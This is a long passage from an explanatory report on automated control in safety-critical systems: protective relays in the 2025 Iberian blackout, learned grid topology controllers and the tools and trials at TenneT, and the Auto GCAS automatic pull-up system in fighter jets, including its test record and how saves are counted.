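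That makes advance warning valuable. Albustami and Taha propose a program that checks possible events against the settings of every plant's overvoltage relay. When applied to the simulated grid before the collapse, it flagged the coming drop in output as dangerous. Checking 74 possible events took 220 seconds, which would be too slow in the last minute but quick enough to run before operators switch in a line. The program also needs data that grid operators often lack. On the benchmark grids, it could not assess 98% of the plants when it had only the voltages on the main transmission lines. A learned controller for load shedding would have the same limit if nobody measured the voltage at the relays.

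### The relays that switched too early

heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* names a lack of automation as one of the causes. That is fair as far as the reactors go. But the relays that disconnected the generators were automatic controllers too, and they were quick.

An overvoltage relay protects one plant's equipment. At Granada, the relay measured voltage on the 220-kilovolt side of the transformer. The transformer's fixed ratio left that side closer to its limit than the main grid was. The relay tripped at 10% above nominal with no delay, while the main grid was only about 4.5% above. The trip may have been sensible protection for the transformer, but it was a false activation given the voltage on the main grid.

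Other relays had similar problems. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten trips broke the applicable requirements, and that some relays acted instantly on a voltage measured away from the plant's connection to the grid. The rules also left little margin between normal operation and disconnection, so better compliance would not have solved everything. Meyer-Tien points out in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators could legally disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts, while the grid could legally operate at up to 435. Small solar installations, including household ones, also tripped on high voltage, and local network companies could not monitor them in real time.

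Slower relays can reduce cascading trips. On the benchmark model of Britain's grid, lengthening the relay delay from 50 to 200 milliseconds cut a cascade from 17 trips to 6, although it made little difference on the other grids. A momentary voltage peak passes before the slower relay acts, so the plant stays connected and keeps absorbing reactive power. But its equipment has to withstand the high voltage for longer.

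On 22 April, six days before the blackout, high voltage disconnected an oil refinery in Cartagena and ten substations belonging to Adif, the Spanish rail infrastructure company, according to IIT Comillas, a university research institute in Madrid. Some of the plants that tripped that day tripped again in the first seconds of the blackout sequence, according to testimony to an inquiry by the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of Spain's parliament.

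### Repairs and the argument over blame

The panel wants all generators, including renewable plants, to actively control voltage. It also recommends a common operating range of 380 to 420 kilovolts across Europe, which would leave at least 15 kilovolts between normal operation and the voltage at which Spanish plants may disconnect. It recommends that plant owners check their protection settings, that grid operators monitor in real time how much fast reactive power they have left, and that defence plans take account of fast voltage changes as well as frequency. ENTSO-E considers all of this feasible with existing technology.

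At the time of the blackout, Spain's rules did not allow renewable plants to control voltage, even though the plants were technically able to, as the solar industry argued in Strategic Energy's *The ENTSO-E report issued today does not blame renewables for the blackout* (2025). Spain made one of the most important changes early, on 12 June 2025, when it revised the relevant procedure, P.O. 7.4, to allow this. Strategic Energy reported that full implementation was still some months away in October.

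The blackout also set off a political argument about Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants. The government has rejected the claim that these policies exposed the grid to a blackout (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). Its investigation found that some generating plants had disconnected improperly, before the voltage went outside the legal limits.

Red Eléctrica mainly blames conventional power stations that did not control voltage as P.O. 7.4 required. In its simulation of the same incident with those plants complying, Spain stayed connected to France and synchronised with the rest of Europe. The power companies' association, aelēc, blames Red Eléctrica. According to a study aelēc commissioned, described in Strategic Energy's *The blackout could have been prevented* (2025), the system was running with only 60% of its usual margin for absorbing reactive power,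 and Andalusia had just 7.5% of its potential available.

Both accounts can be partly true. The power engineer Bialek, whose analysis appears in *Reassessing Clean Power 2030 Pathway Using Real Time Records* (2026), lists both an unusually low number of conventional plants on the system, with few in the south, and the failure of some of them to control voltage as planned. The panel found that several conventional plants had matched their reactive power target in fewer than 75% of samples that morning, but it did not assign liability or find that they had broken the rules.

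Red Eléctrica is also a party to the dispute, and its simulation depends on what compliance would have meant in practice. According to Albustami and Taha, the old procedure did not specify how fast a plant had to respond. Red Eléctrica checked performance afterwards from 12 samples an hour, and a plant passed if 9 were on target. The samples were five minutes apart, so the whole collapse could have happened between two of them.

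## Learning controllers for the high-voltage grid

On 28 April 2025, Spain's operators had about a minute to stop an overvoltage. Operators usually have more time to deal with an overloaded line, which heats up because it carries too much current. If nobody reduces the current, automatic protection disconnects the line and its power moves to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn. Operators can often predict this hours ahead and prevent it by changing switch settings. The number of possible settings is enormous, so researchers have trained controllers to search through them.

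### Regrouping circuits at a substation

Grid operators can relieve a line through redispatch, which means paying some power stations to produce less and others to produce more. Topology control is much cheaper because it only changes how circuits connect inside a substation. Many substations have two busbars, the heavy conductors that circuits connect to, with a switch called a coupler between them. When the coupler is closed, the two busbars act as one. When it is open, each circuit is connected to one busbar or the other, and power can't flow between the busbars inside the substation.

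Suppose two lines bring power from the same region into a substation that supplies two towns. Town X uses 80 megawatts and town Y uses 70. Line 1 has half the impedance (opposition to current) of line 2, so it carries two-thirds of the total, or 100 megawatts, and line 2 carries 50. Each line can safely carry only 90, so line 1 is overloaded. The operator connects line 1 and town X to one busbar and line 2 and town Y to the other, then opens the coupler between them. Line 1 now carries 80 megawatts and line 2 carries 70, and no power station has changed its output. This reduces redundancy, because if line 1 fails, town X loses its only supply.

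There are 2ⁿ ways to assign n circuits to two busbars. Swapping the busbars makes no electrical difference, which leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ distinct groupings. Of the eight groupings in the four-circuit example, two solve the problem, three cut off at least one town, and three overload a line. A substation with six circuits has 32 groupings, and ten such substations have 32¹⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. Checking them all at a thousand per second would take about 36,000 years.

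Operators also want the grid to pass the N-1 test, which means it can lose any one line or transformer without overloading anything else. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers looking for remedies by hand, drawing on experience and trying each idea in a simulator. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, says in its *Network Topology Optimisation* project that manual methods become harder once two or three switching actions have to work together.

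Mussi and colleagues express the time budget as a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action takes. Deciding faster does not shorten the action, which can be slow on a grid. Koster (2025) observed operators at the Dutch grid company TenneT for the thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, and reports that even routine switching requires coordination with people on site, because the switching could endanger maintenance staff nearby.

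### Training on a simulated grid

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. *Trusted-AI tools to support operators in the Energy Transition* (2026), a presentation by the French software company Artelys, describes how this applies to topology control. The state is the set of power flows on the grid, the action is a change to the topology, and the reward is a number that measures how well the controller performed. A power-flow simulator stands in for the real grid.

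Training repeats one cycle many times. The program, or agent, receives the state and picks an action. The simulator calculates the new flows, advances to the next time step and returns a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's decision rule to favor actions that lead to a higher total reward. Because the algorithm uses the total, an action that relieves one line now but overloads another an hour later scores badly. Engineers don't have to specify which substation to regroup in each situation.

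### The French competitions

From 2019 to 2023, RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, and its partners held a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network. According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the first contest used a small grid with 20 lines, 11 loads and 5 generators. The 2020 contest used a grid with 59 lines, 37 loads and 22 generators.

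*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) describes the rules of the 2020 competition. Each agent had to keep customers supplied for a set period, and could see the complete state of the grid at every step. Regrouping circuits was much cheaper than changing a generator's output, which favoured agents that solved problems by switching. Participants could train their agents with any reward they chose.

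The winners combined learning with fixed rules or search. According to Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, the 2019 winner trained a neural network first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, but added a fixed rule that left the grid alone until a line came close to its limit. All the later solutions used such a threshold. Early entrants also had the network propose several actions, tried them in the simulator and took the best. The 2022 winner extended this to a search through sequences of actions, modelled on AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. The 2023 winners returned to a simpler kind of reinforcement learning and added hand-written rules. Several entries without reinforcement learning finished in the top three, so the contests are weaker evidence for learning than the list of winners suggests.

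The organisers' paper, *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), concludes that the first contest showed real-time topology controllers to be possible, but that an important gap remained between the agents and the best achievable result. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) warns that competitors had often partly tailored their methods to a particular contest. An agent tuned this way might do much worse on a different grid.

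Agents that only react have a more basic weakness, which Zetto and colleagues attribute to their inability to look ahead. They choose an action that suits the present flows but can't predict its effects several steps later. If the action sets off a chain of overloads, the agent detects them only as they happen.

### Results up to 2026

In August 2026, Zetto and colleagues compared the main approaches on the 2019 grid. Each scenario lasts 8,064 steps of five minutes, or 28 days. The table gives the average time each controller kept the grid running.

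| Controller | Days survived, out of 28 | Share of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Basic deep Q-learning, an early method | 0.3 | 1.1% |
| Doing nothing | 2.9 | 10.5% |
| Standard policy learning, changing generation | 5.8 | 20.7% |
| Standard policy learning, changing topology | 11.3 | 40.3% |
| The same, with easier tasks first | 14.3 | 51.2% |
| Tuned policy learning with hand-written rules | 25.7 | 91.8% |
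| AlphaZero-style search | 26.0 | 92.8% |
| AlphaZero-style search, rewarded only for survival | 27.6 | 98.4% |

The worst agent blacked out the grid in about seven hours, whereas leaving every switch alone would have kept it running for nearly three days. A poorly trained controller can do harm by acting when it shouldn't, which is one reason every serious entrant used an activation threshold.

The search agent stays idle until the load on some line passes 98% of its limit. At each decision, it then runs up to 250 trials of possible switching sequences in the simulator, with more trials for the sequences that look promising. The best version's reward depended only on whether the grid survived. Rewards that mixed several goals generally did worse. Agents given only the line loads learned faster than agents given everything, and their best results were about the same.

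One variant searched without guidance from a learned rule. It still survived about 90% of the period and needed 25 million training steps, compared with about 40 million for the full version. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from looking ahead in a simulator rather than from what the network learned. That helps with checking, since an engineer can inspect a simulated future more easily than a trained network, but it also makes the controller depend heavily on the simulator. In these tests the agent planned on a model of the same grid it was running, whereas an operator has to work with imperfect measurements and forecasts.

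Zetto and colleagues regard the 14-substation benchmark as effectively solved. The 98.4% score is excellent, but it measures average survival time. If the failed simulations ended halfway through on average, about three in every hundred simulated months would have ended in a blackout. The scenarios are much harsher than normal operation, so this rate is not a forecast for a real grid. The figures also average the best result from each of four training runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance.

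### Emergency load shedding

Engineers can set up load shedding as a learning problem in the same way. The state would be the voltages and frequency after a fault, and the action would be how much demand to disconnect at each substation. The reward would penalise lost supply and voltages or frequencies outside safe limits. Such a controller might not have disconnected demand when the voltage was too high, unlike the relays in Spain, which responded only to frequency.

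The contest results are not evidence that this would work. The contest simulator calculates steady-state power flows every five minutes, but training a load-shedding controller requires one that tracks voltages and frequency over fractions of a second. The controller would also have to outperform existing relays, rather than operators, across many kinds of disturbance, including ones its designers left out of training.

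### The missing comparison with operators

The contest results compare controllers with doing nothing and with other programs, but not with trained operators facing the same emergencies. Zetto and colleagues' best agent lasted more than nine times as long as doing nothing, but any competent operator would act if a line were overloaded for hours. The data therefore don't show whether the agent is better or worse than an experienced operator.

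The closest thing to a human baseline comes from TenneT, which built a planning program for part of its 110-kilovolt grid. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues report that the program's plans were a significant improvement on the strategies that operators often consider, but they don't show the data. The comparison was also limited to next-day planning, so it provides little evidence about whether the program or the operators would do better in an emergency.

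Even a fair contest would need a definition of a good decision. Koster found that TenneT's operators sometimes accept an N-1 loading of 100% to 120%, which means that a particular failure would cause an overload. They weigh that risk against the cost of redispatch, and they may wait if they expect changes in the market or the weather to solve the problem. An agent rewarded only for keeping the grid running would not make these trade-offs. A useful trial would give operators and the agent the same forecasts and costs, and would record the overloads, switching actions and spending of each.

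### A tool in a real control room

GridOptions is one of the first AI-based decision tools in a transmission control room, according to Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. But it searches by ordinary optimisation, using rules that engineers wrote, so it is not a learned controller.

The tool covers nine substations. It first uses a fast approximation to calculate the line loads for every relevant topology, with all equipment working and after each possible single failure. It keeps the topologies that stay within limits for long stretches of the day, then looks for good sequences of them. The sequences trade lower line loads against less switching. A more exact simulator checks the 20 to 30 that remain, and the operator compares them on a dashboard. Fairly simple plans often reduce the load on congested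 lines by 10% to 20%.

The version TenneT first deployed does less than this. Computing everything afresh took too long, and operators could not have absorbed a set of unfamiliar plans every day. So TenneT accepted somewhat lower performance and gave the control room a fixed shortlist of plans that people understood. The developers update it perhaps once a month, after going through the new plans with operators.

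The work at TenneT also weakens the argument that the number of combinations makes learning necessary. GridOptions allows at most three open couplers at once and requires at least two lines or transformers on each busbar. Restrictions like these remove most of the combinations before the search begins. Operators also want to keep one topology for hours at a time, so the method in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) treats each such stretch as a single block, which leaves far fewer plans to compare. On real TenneT data for a highly congested day, it found every best trade-off in under three minutes, not counting the time needed to calculate the line loads.

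An evolutionary search, which improves plans by repeatedly varying and selecting them, missed some of the most useful ones. These needed little switching and had no overloads in the N-1 test. Nobody would have known they existed without the exact answer. On grids too large for an exact method, learned controllers could also miss such plans without anyone noticing. Learning may still be worthwhile on those grids, or when operators need an answer in seconds.

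Groeneveld and colleagues' guarantee applies only to the simplified power-flow model, which leaves out voltage. They warn that a plan that avoids overloads in this model may still be unsafe because of voltage, stability or protective relay settings. Voltage and relay settings were central to the Iberian collapse, so a plan that was optimal for line loads could still have been dangerous that day.

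### What happened when operators tried it

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (2025), Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, who are senior operators at TenneT. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four had no trouble, two had a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two asked for help more often. Nobody failed a task. Their trust in AI tools averaged 69 out of 100.

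The tool also got excellent scores for ease of use and workload, but from only three operators, two of whom the researchers had picked because they had done especially well on the tasks. More importantly, the trial never gave the operators poor advice. It shows that they can use the tool, but not whether they make better decisions with it or would notice a bad plan, so it leaves open Bainbridge's question of how a supervisor knows when to disbelieve the computer.

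The trial received funding from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report for the year to September 2025, describes 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, along with simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures. It explains how to measure operators' trust and workload but gives no results from trials with operators. One of the project's products, a grid assistant called AINETUS, is now open source. According to Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, the project runs until March 2027, and one of its aims is for the assistant to alert the operator when poor data prevents it from working fully by itself.

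### Permission to advise

Current tools mostly advise operators. Leyli-abadi and colleagues distinguish three arrangements: people make every decision with help from AI, people and AI share decisions, or AI runs whole tasks while a person supervises. GridOptions works only in the first way, and Koster likewise found that TenneT's operators always carry out the actions themselves. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want GridOptions to prove reliable, robust and explainable before TenneT tries the other two arrangements.

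The same appears to be true more widely, based on the available surveys. NESO found topology tools partly developed and in operation at 13 transmission companies in Europe, Asia and the United States, with savings of up to $100 million. In most cases, a support team runs the simulations and advises the operators. NESO estimates that full automation would take several years and cost £50 million to £100 million.

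Newer assistants have similar limits. The German research organisation Fraunhofer presented GridCompanion in April 2026. The German engineering association VDE (2026) reports that the assistant helps with analysis but does not intervene in the grid. GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, uses language models to coordinate several specialised programs and suggest strategies. It takes its numbers from established engineering tools to guard against invented figures.

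Keeping a person in charge has little disadvantage when planning for the next day, because the operator has time to look through several options the evening before. The FLISR results suggest that even a delay of minutes can be tolerable. The disadvantage is greater when a line is already overloaded and the operator must decide soon. Even then, a faster decision may not help. In one case that Koster observed, the remedy was to reduce a power plant's output, and the operators had to wait for the companies involved to respond.

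There are also technical reasons for caution. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) notes that tiny changes to the input can mislead data-driven models, and that missing or wrong data is common on real grids. It describes a workflow in which the operator sees a recommended action with its predicted effect and the model's confidence, and can accept it, ask for an explanation or look for something else. Artelys named data, both for training a model and for running it, as the main obstacle to moving from the contests to the control room, whereas agents in the 2020 contest could see everything.

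### When many operators use AI

In the French contests, one agent runs the whole grid. A real grid has many companies making decisions, and some will adopt AI before others. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues simulated this for the US research organisation RAND in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (2025). The "operators" in their model don't control switches. They are generating companies, which choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which choose how much demand to take on.

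Each company's payoff has two parts:

payoff = own gain or cost − λ × |demand + losses − generation|

The second term penalises everyone when supply and demand don't match, and λ sets the size of the penalty. At each step the program picks one company at random, and that company chooses an action with a probability proportional to exp(T × payoff). If T is large, the company nearly always takes the best action. Otherwise it sometimes takes a bad one. Companies with AI can choose from all possible actions, while the others can only choose actions close to their current one.

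With three AI-equipped companies of each type, the grid reached a good overall result quickly and stayed fairly stable. With six or more of each, it improved faster at first, but more of the 50 runs later moved towards a much worse equilibrium.

The slide starts with a rare bad choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company without AI can change its output by only 5 megawatts at a time. If it moves the wrong way, the next company can easily correct the error. A company with AI might move 100 megawatts the wrong way. A neighbour that can move only 5 can't correct this, and the next company to act may be of the wrong type or make its own mistake. Companies without AI steady the system because their mistakes are small.

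In the study's model, companies that lack AI can't move far enough to compensate. RAND's plain-language article about the study instead attributes the result to these companies struggling to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, but companies in the model don't try to interpret anything.

The result depends heavily on what "AI" means in the model. AI-equipped companies have a wider choice of actions but the same tendency to pick a bad one occasionally, and they don't learn from experience. Tapia and colleagues also tried making these companies faster, less likely to lose communications, or better at picking the best action, but none of these changes caused a similar decline. Restricting every company to small moves left a final shortfall from the best result about 60 times as large as with three AI-equipped companies of each type.

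Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the earlier study on which they based their model, and the model has no lines that can overload. It is therefore weak evidence about how a real grid would behave, but the mechanism is plausible wherever one controller can make a large change and the others only small ones. Tapia and colleagues suggest limiting the range of actions open to AI or keeping it away from critical points on the grid. GridOptions already has a limit of this kind, since it allows at most three open couplers.

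## Automatic pull-up in fighter aircraft

Grid operators usually have time to consider a program's advice, but a fighter pilot who passes out in a dive can't respond in the few seconds available. The US Air Force therefore lets software fly the aircraft away from the ground without the pilot's approval. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on F-16s in late 2014. The switch here is a change of control mode, from the pilot to an autopilot and back.

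Fighter pilots can fly a working aircraft into the ground when they black out, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. Blackouts can happen in hard turns, when blood drains from the pilot's brain. According to the Air Force Materiel Command, such crashes had destroyed 87 F-16s and killed 69 people between the aircraft's introduction in 1979 and the decision to adopt Auto GCAS. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF to Begin Fielding F-16 Collision Avoidance System* gives the Air Force's estimate that these crashes account for 75% of F-16 deaths and 26% of aircraft losses.

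### From terrain map to pull-up

Skoog, who managed the project at NASA, describes the calculation that the software repeats during flight in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*.

1. Navigation equipment supplies the aircraft's position, speed and attitude.
2. The software scans a stored terrain map around the aircraft's path. It keeps only the highest point at each distance, which reduces the landscape to a simple profile.
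3. It predicts an escape: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and a straight climb. The prediction depends on the aircraft's weight, external load and available thrust.
4. It compares the escape path with the terrain profile, allowing for errors in both. If the path is clear, the pilot keeps control.
5. When the escape is about to become the last one available, the autopilot takes over and flies it.
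6. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, the autopilot hands control back.

Engineers wrote the flight model and the rules, so Auto GCAS is not a learned controller.

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees over flat ground at 800 feet per second, or about 545 miles per hour. It loses 400 feet of height every second. Rolling level takes one second and costs 400 feet. If the speed stays constant and the pull reaches 5 g at once, the height lost in the pull is

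(v²/g) × ln[(5 − cos γ)/4]

where v is the speed, γ is the dive angle and g is 32.2 feet per second squared. This comes to about 650 feet, so the whole escape needs 1,050. A margin of 450 feet for errors in the map and the navigation brings the total to 1,500.

If the aircraft is now at 5,500 feet, it will reach 1,500 feet in 10 seconds, and Auto GCAS does nothing until then. When the system takes over, the aircraft is 3.75 seconds from hitting the ground on its present path, but only about 1.1 seconds from the point where the roll and pull would no longer save it. Engineers call those 1.1 seconds the available reaction time. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, the roll and pull would use about 3,000 feet, so no single alarm height could suit both dives.

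### Why the pull-up comes so late

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the designers' three requirements in order of priority. First, the system must do no harm, which means it must not cause a departure from controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, ground attack, dogfighting or close formation flying. Third, it must prevent collisions.

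Preventing ground collisions, the system's purpose, comes last among its priorities because fighter pilots dive at the ground deliberately. A controller that kept interrupting them could spoil an attack or cause an accident, and pilots would then have good reason to switch it off. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above the recovery. A former F-16 pilot recalls in Fighter Sweep that an older, warning-only system usually gave its warnings late or at very low altitude, and still produced nuisance alarms and false calls to pull up.

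A warning system must allow time for the pilot to react. If a pilot needs two seconds, the warning in the worked example must come at 2,300 feet instead of 1,500. A pilot who had planned to pull out at 2,000 feet would then get an alarm on a safe dive. Setting the alarm lower would avoid this but leave some pilots too little time. An automatic pull-up doesn't need those two seconds, so it can wait until almost any pilot who intended to pull out would already have done so.

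For the F-35, the general requirement was an available reaction time of less than 1.5 seconds. Peticolas, Ascencio and colleagues (2019), in *F-35 AGCAS Testing*, report what happened in flight:

| Recoveries | Available reaction time of 1.5 s or less | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.1% | 1.74 s | 5.01 s |
| Dives shallower than 45 degrees | 50.6% | 1.60 s | 4.31 s |
| Dives steeper than 45 degrees | 20.0% | 2.17 s | 5.01 s |

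The software's predictions always met the requirement, but the aircraft recovered better than predicted. More than half the pull-ups therefore began earlier than the requirement called for. Starting early left more room for error but made the system more likely to interrupt a pilot who was about to recover anyway. Only one recovery went below the set minimum clearance, by a slight amount.

A planned dive is hard to tell from an emergency. In a split-S, for example, the pilot rolls upside down and pulls through a descending half-loop. The F-16 system sometimes activated unnecessarily when pilots did this at high g. The F-35 software can predict a recovery that continues the pilot's pull, which loses less height, so the software can wait longer before activating.

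The first requirement also affects how the system handles poor data. Skoog describes integrity checks that allow a manoeuvre only if it is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. The system is therefore designed to risk a missed activation rather than a false one when its inputs are unreliable.

### From a research aircraft to the fleet

By 2009 the Air Force had spent 22 years developing collision avoidance on a research F-16. More than 40 evaluation pilots had flown it, and it had made over 2,500 automatic recoveries. In 1995 the system prevented the loss of the research aircraft.

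Early versions had problems with data, according to *Air Force F-35s Are Getting Ground Collision Avoidance Tech 7 Years Early* (2019), and engineers reworked the system between 2003 and 2010. Shapiro also blames a flawed analysis of accidents, which led the Air Force to halt the programme. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis left out flying hours and so gave no accident rates. After adding the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too slowly or could not act at all, rather than from combat or mechanical failure. In 2001 the test pilot Aaron George and the photographer Judson Brohmer had died when their jet flew into the ground. The commander of George's old squadron later said that an automatic pull-up, which their jet lacked, could have saved them, according to the Air Force Reserve Command.

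Testing the system meant aiming an aircraft at a mountain. Skoog planned to simulate every run first, then begin with at least four seconds of available reaction time. The crews could reduce this to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping at the limit of their comfort. Staff in a control room watched height, speed, dive angle and bank angle, and could call for the pilot to abort. The planned tests ranged from 200 knots to maximum speed and included vertical dives and inverted flight.

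Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (October 2010) reports that the research tests ended with the 103rd flight. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups with no failures. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the total at about 1,600 in 141 flight hours, or roughly one every five minutes. The tests are therefore good evidence that the pull-up works when an aircraft is heading for the ground, but weaker evidence about how often it would interrupt ordinary flying. The crews also flew manoeuvres chosen to provoke nuisance activations, but a rate of one false activation every thousand hours would probably not have shown up in 141.

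The Air Force then completed operational testing at Eglin Air Force Base in the summer of 2014. A software release put Auto GCAS into the fleet that autumn (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*).

Work on the F-35 system went faster because its designers copied much of the F-16 system. Test flights began on 31 October 2018, and after only three days the test force allowed the system to operate on all its development flights without special monitoring. Peticolas and colleagues first tested airworthiness and the interlocks that stop the system from acting when it would be unsafe, then tested performance and nuisance activations. NAVAIR's *Auto-GCAS team integrates life-saving system on F-35, wins Collier trophy* reports that the Navy's version flew low through West Virginia in June 2019 to check for false warnings.

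These tests found faults that simulation might easily miss. Overly sensitive monitors reported failures unnecessarily. One bad tile in the local terrain map could make the software declare the aircraft off the map, even when every tile it was scanning was good. The software then assumed the ground was flat, which would offer little protection from a mountain ahead.

### What counts as a save

In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor radioed "two recover" at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over at about the time of the third call, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2022, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*).

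The instructor didn't know whether the student or the software had pulled the aircraft up until after the flight, when the instructor and student watched the recording of the pilot's head-up display.

Even a recording doesn't always show whether Auto GCAS saved the aircraft, because the pilot may wake up and help. This happened over Nevada in January and July 2020. In Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*, the Air Force Safety Center explains that both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and assisted it, but too late to have avoided the ground by themselves. Auto GCAS had activated at about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000 in the other. Counting an event as a save therefore means judging what would have happened without the system. That judgement is fairly reliable over a few seconds of flight, where speed and dive angle determine most of the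 outcome, and much more reliable than the FLISR utilities' estimates of how long a power cut would have lasted.

The official counts differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16 and helped develop the system, gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli division repeated the higher figures and described them as a minimum, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

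In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives and more than 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet. The number of lives saved already exceeds that forecast. All 12 aircraft in Lockheed Martin's count are F-16s, so the count includes no confirmed saves to support the F-35 programme's forecast that Auto GCAS will prevent more than 26 ground collisions.

### What the count leaves out

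The count of aircraft saved does not give a rate, because it has no denominator such as flying hours. Mapes found the same weakness in the earlier accident analysis. The system had saved 10 F-16s by 2021, and Lockheed Martin's total had reached only 12 by the end of 2026. The count may have risen slowly because pilots got into fewer dangerous dives, because the aircraft flew fewer hours, or because the published figure lags behind events. Flying hours and a dated list of activations would help to distinguish these explanations.

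There is also no comparison group. The Air Force fitted Auto GCAS to newer F-16s first, so comparing them with the rest would confuse the system's effect with differences in aircraft age, missions and pilots. A before-and-after comparison has a similar problem, because training and flying change over the years. It would be best to compare ground collisions per 100,000 flying hours in squadrons with similar missions as each received the system.

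AFRL and Lockheed Martin don't publish, alongside their totals of saves, how many equipped aircraft hit the ground anyway. AFRL claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions, but 12 saves can't establish that. Even if the system prevented only 90% of crashes, it would have a 28% chance of succeeding in all of its first 12 emergencies (0.9¹²).

A full account would also include unnecessary pull-ups. The test pilots rated these from "non-nuisance" to "unsafe", depending on how far the aircraft left its intended path and whether the pilot could still complete the mission. A similar record from everyday squadron flying would show how often unnecessary pull-ups disrupt or endanger flights, which could then be weighed against the crashes the system prevents.

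### Aircraft without it and crashes it did not prevent

Some pilots died because the system reached their aircraft too late or not at all. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in November and December 2014 after becoming disoriented, just as the Air Force was starting to install the system. It saved two other pilots in its first four months of service.

Auto GCAS now protects more than 600 American F-16s of the Block 40 and 50 production series. By 2021 it was also on 98% of Air Force and Air National Guard F-35s. Older F-16s were harder to equip because they have analogue flight controls. In 2021 the Air Force planned to begin installing the system on more than 300 of them in early 2022. *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Teichmann, 2026) describes expansion and upgrades still under way in April 2026. Israel is about to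 install Auto GCAS on its own F-16s.

Taiwan has had to wait for a version of Auto GCAS that works with its older aircraft. In January 2026 one of its upgraded F-16s, which did not have the system, crashed into the sea. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) also lists fatal blackouts in 2020 and 2022. A former instructor warned against blaming the latest crash only on the missing system, which would not have worked if the mission computer had failed. In July the United States released new flight-control software for testing, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

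The fatal crash of a Thunderbirds display pilot in April 2018 is harder to interpret. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes a split-S that began from inverted flight at about 5,500 feet. The pilot passed out after five seconds, remained incapacitated for about five more, and started to move the controls roughly one second before impact. The report's executive summary attributes the crash to the blackout and doesn't mention Auto GCAS, so it is unclear from the summary whether the aircraft carried the system, whether it was on and whether it acted. A split-S this low leaves little height between a normal pull-out and an emergency, and the F-16 system was already prone to nuisance activations in that manoeuvre.

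Auto GCAS has known gaps even on the aircraft that carry it. The F-16 version has an interlock that prevents it from acting at low speed, where the aircraft may lack the performance to complete the pull-up. The F-35 version can also adjust the throttle, so it doesn't need this restriction.

### Pilots' trust and the power to override

Peticolas and colleagues asked F-35 test pilots to rate the warnings, the force of the pull-up, how easily they could interrupt it, and its military usefulness. Several disliked the chevrons that appear on the helmet display three seconds before a pull-up and converge into an X. They said the symbols distracted them during low-angle gun attacks and made the task harder.

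Such ratings measure acceptance, which is only part of trust. Test pilots fly planned manoeuvres with engineers ready to explain anything strange, whereas a squadron pilot may go years without an activation. Pilots may also trust the system too much. A pilot who expects it to intervene may pull out later or pay less attention to height, and this extra risk-taking would raise the published total. To prevent this, the test team forbade its pilots to rely on the system to avoid the ground.

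The pilot can end a recovery at any time. In the F-35 tests, if the aircraft reached an abort limit during a recovery, pilots had to end the recovery with a paddle switch and then pull out by hand. Pilots can also change the system's mode, or start a recovery themselves when no terrain is near, which helps if they know they are disoriented.

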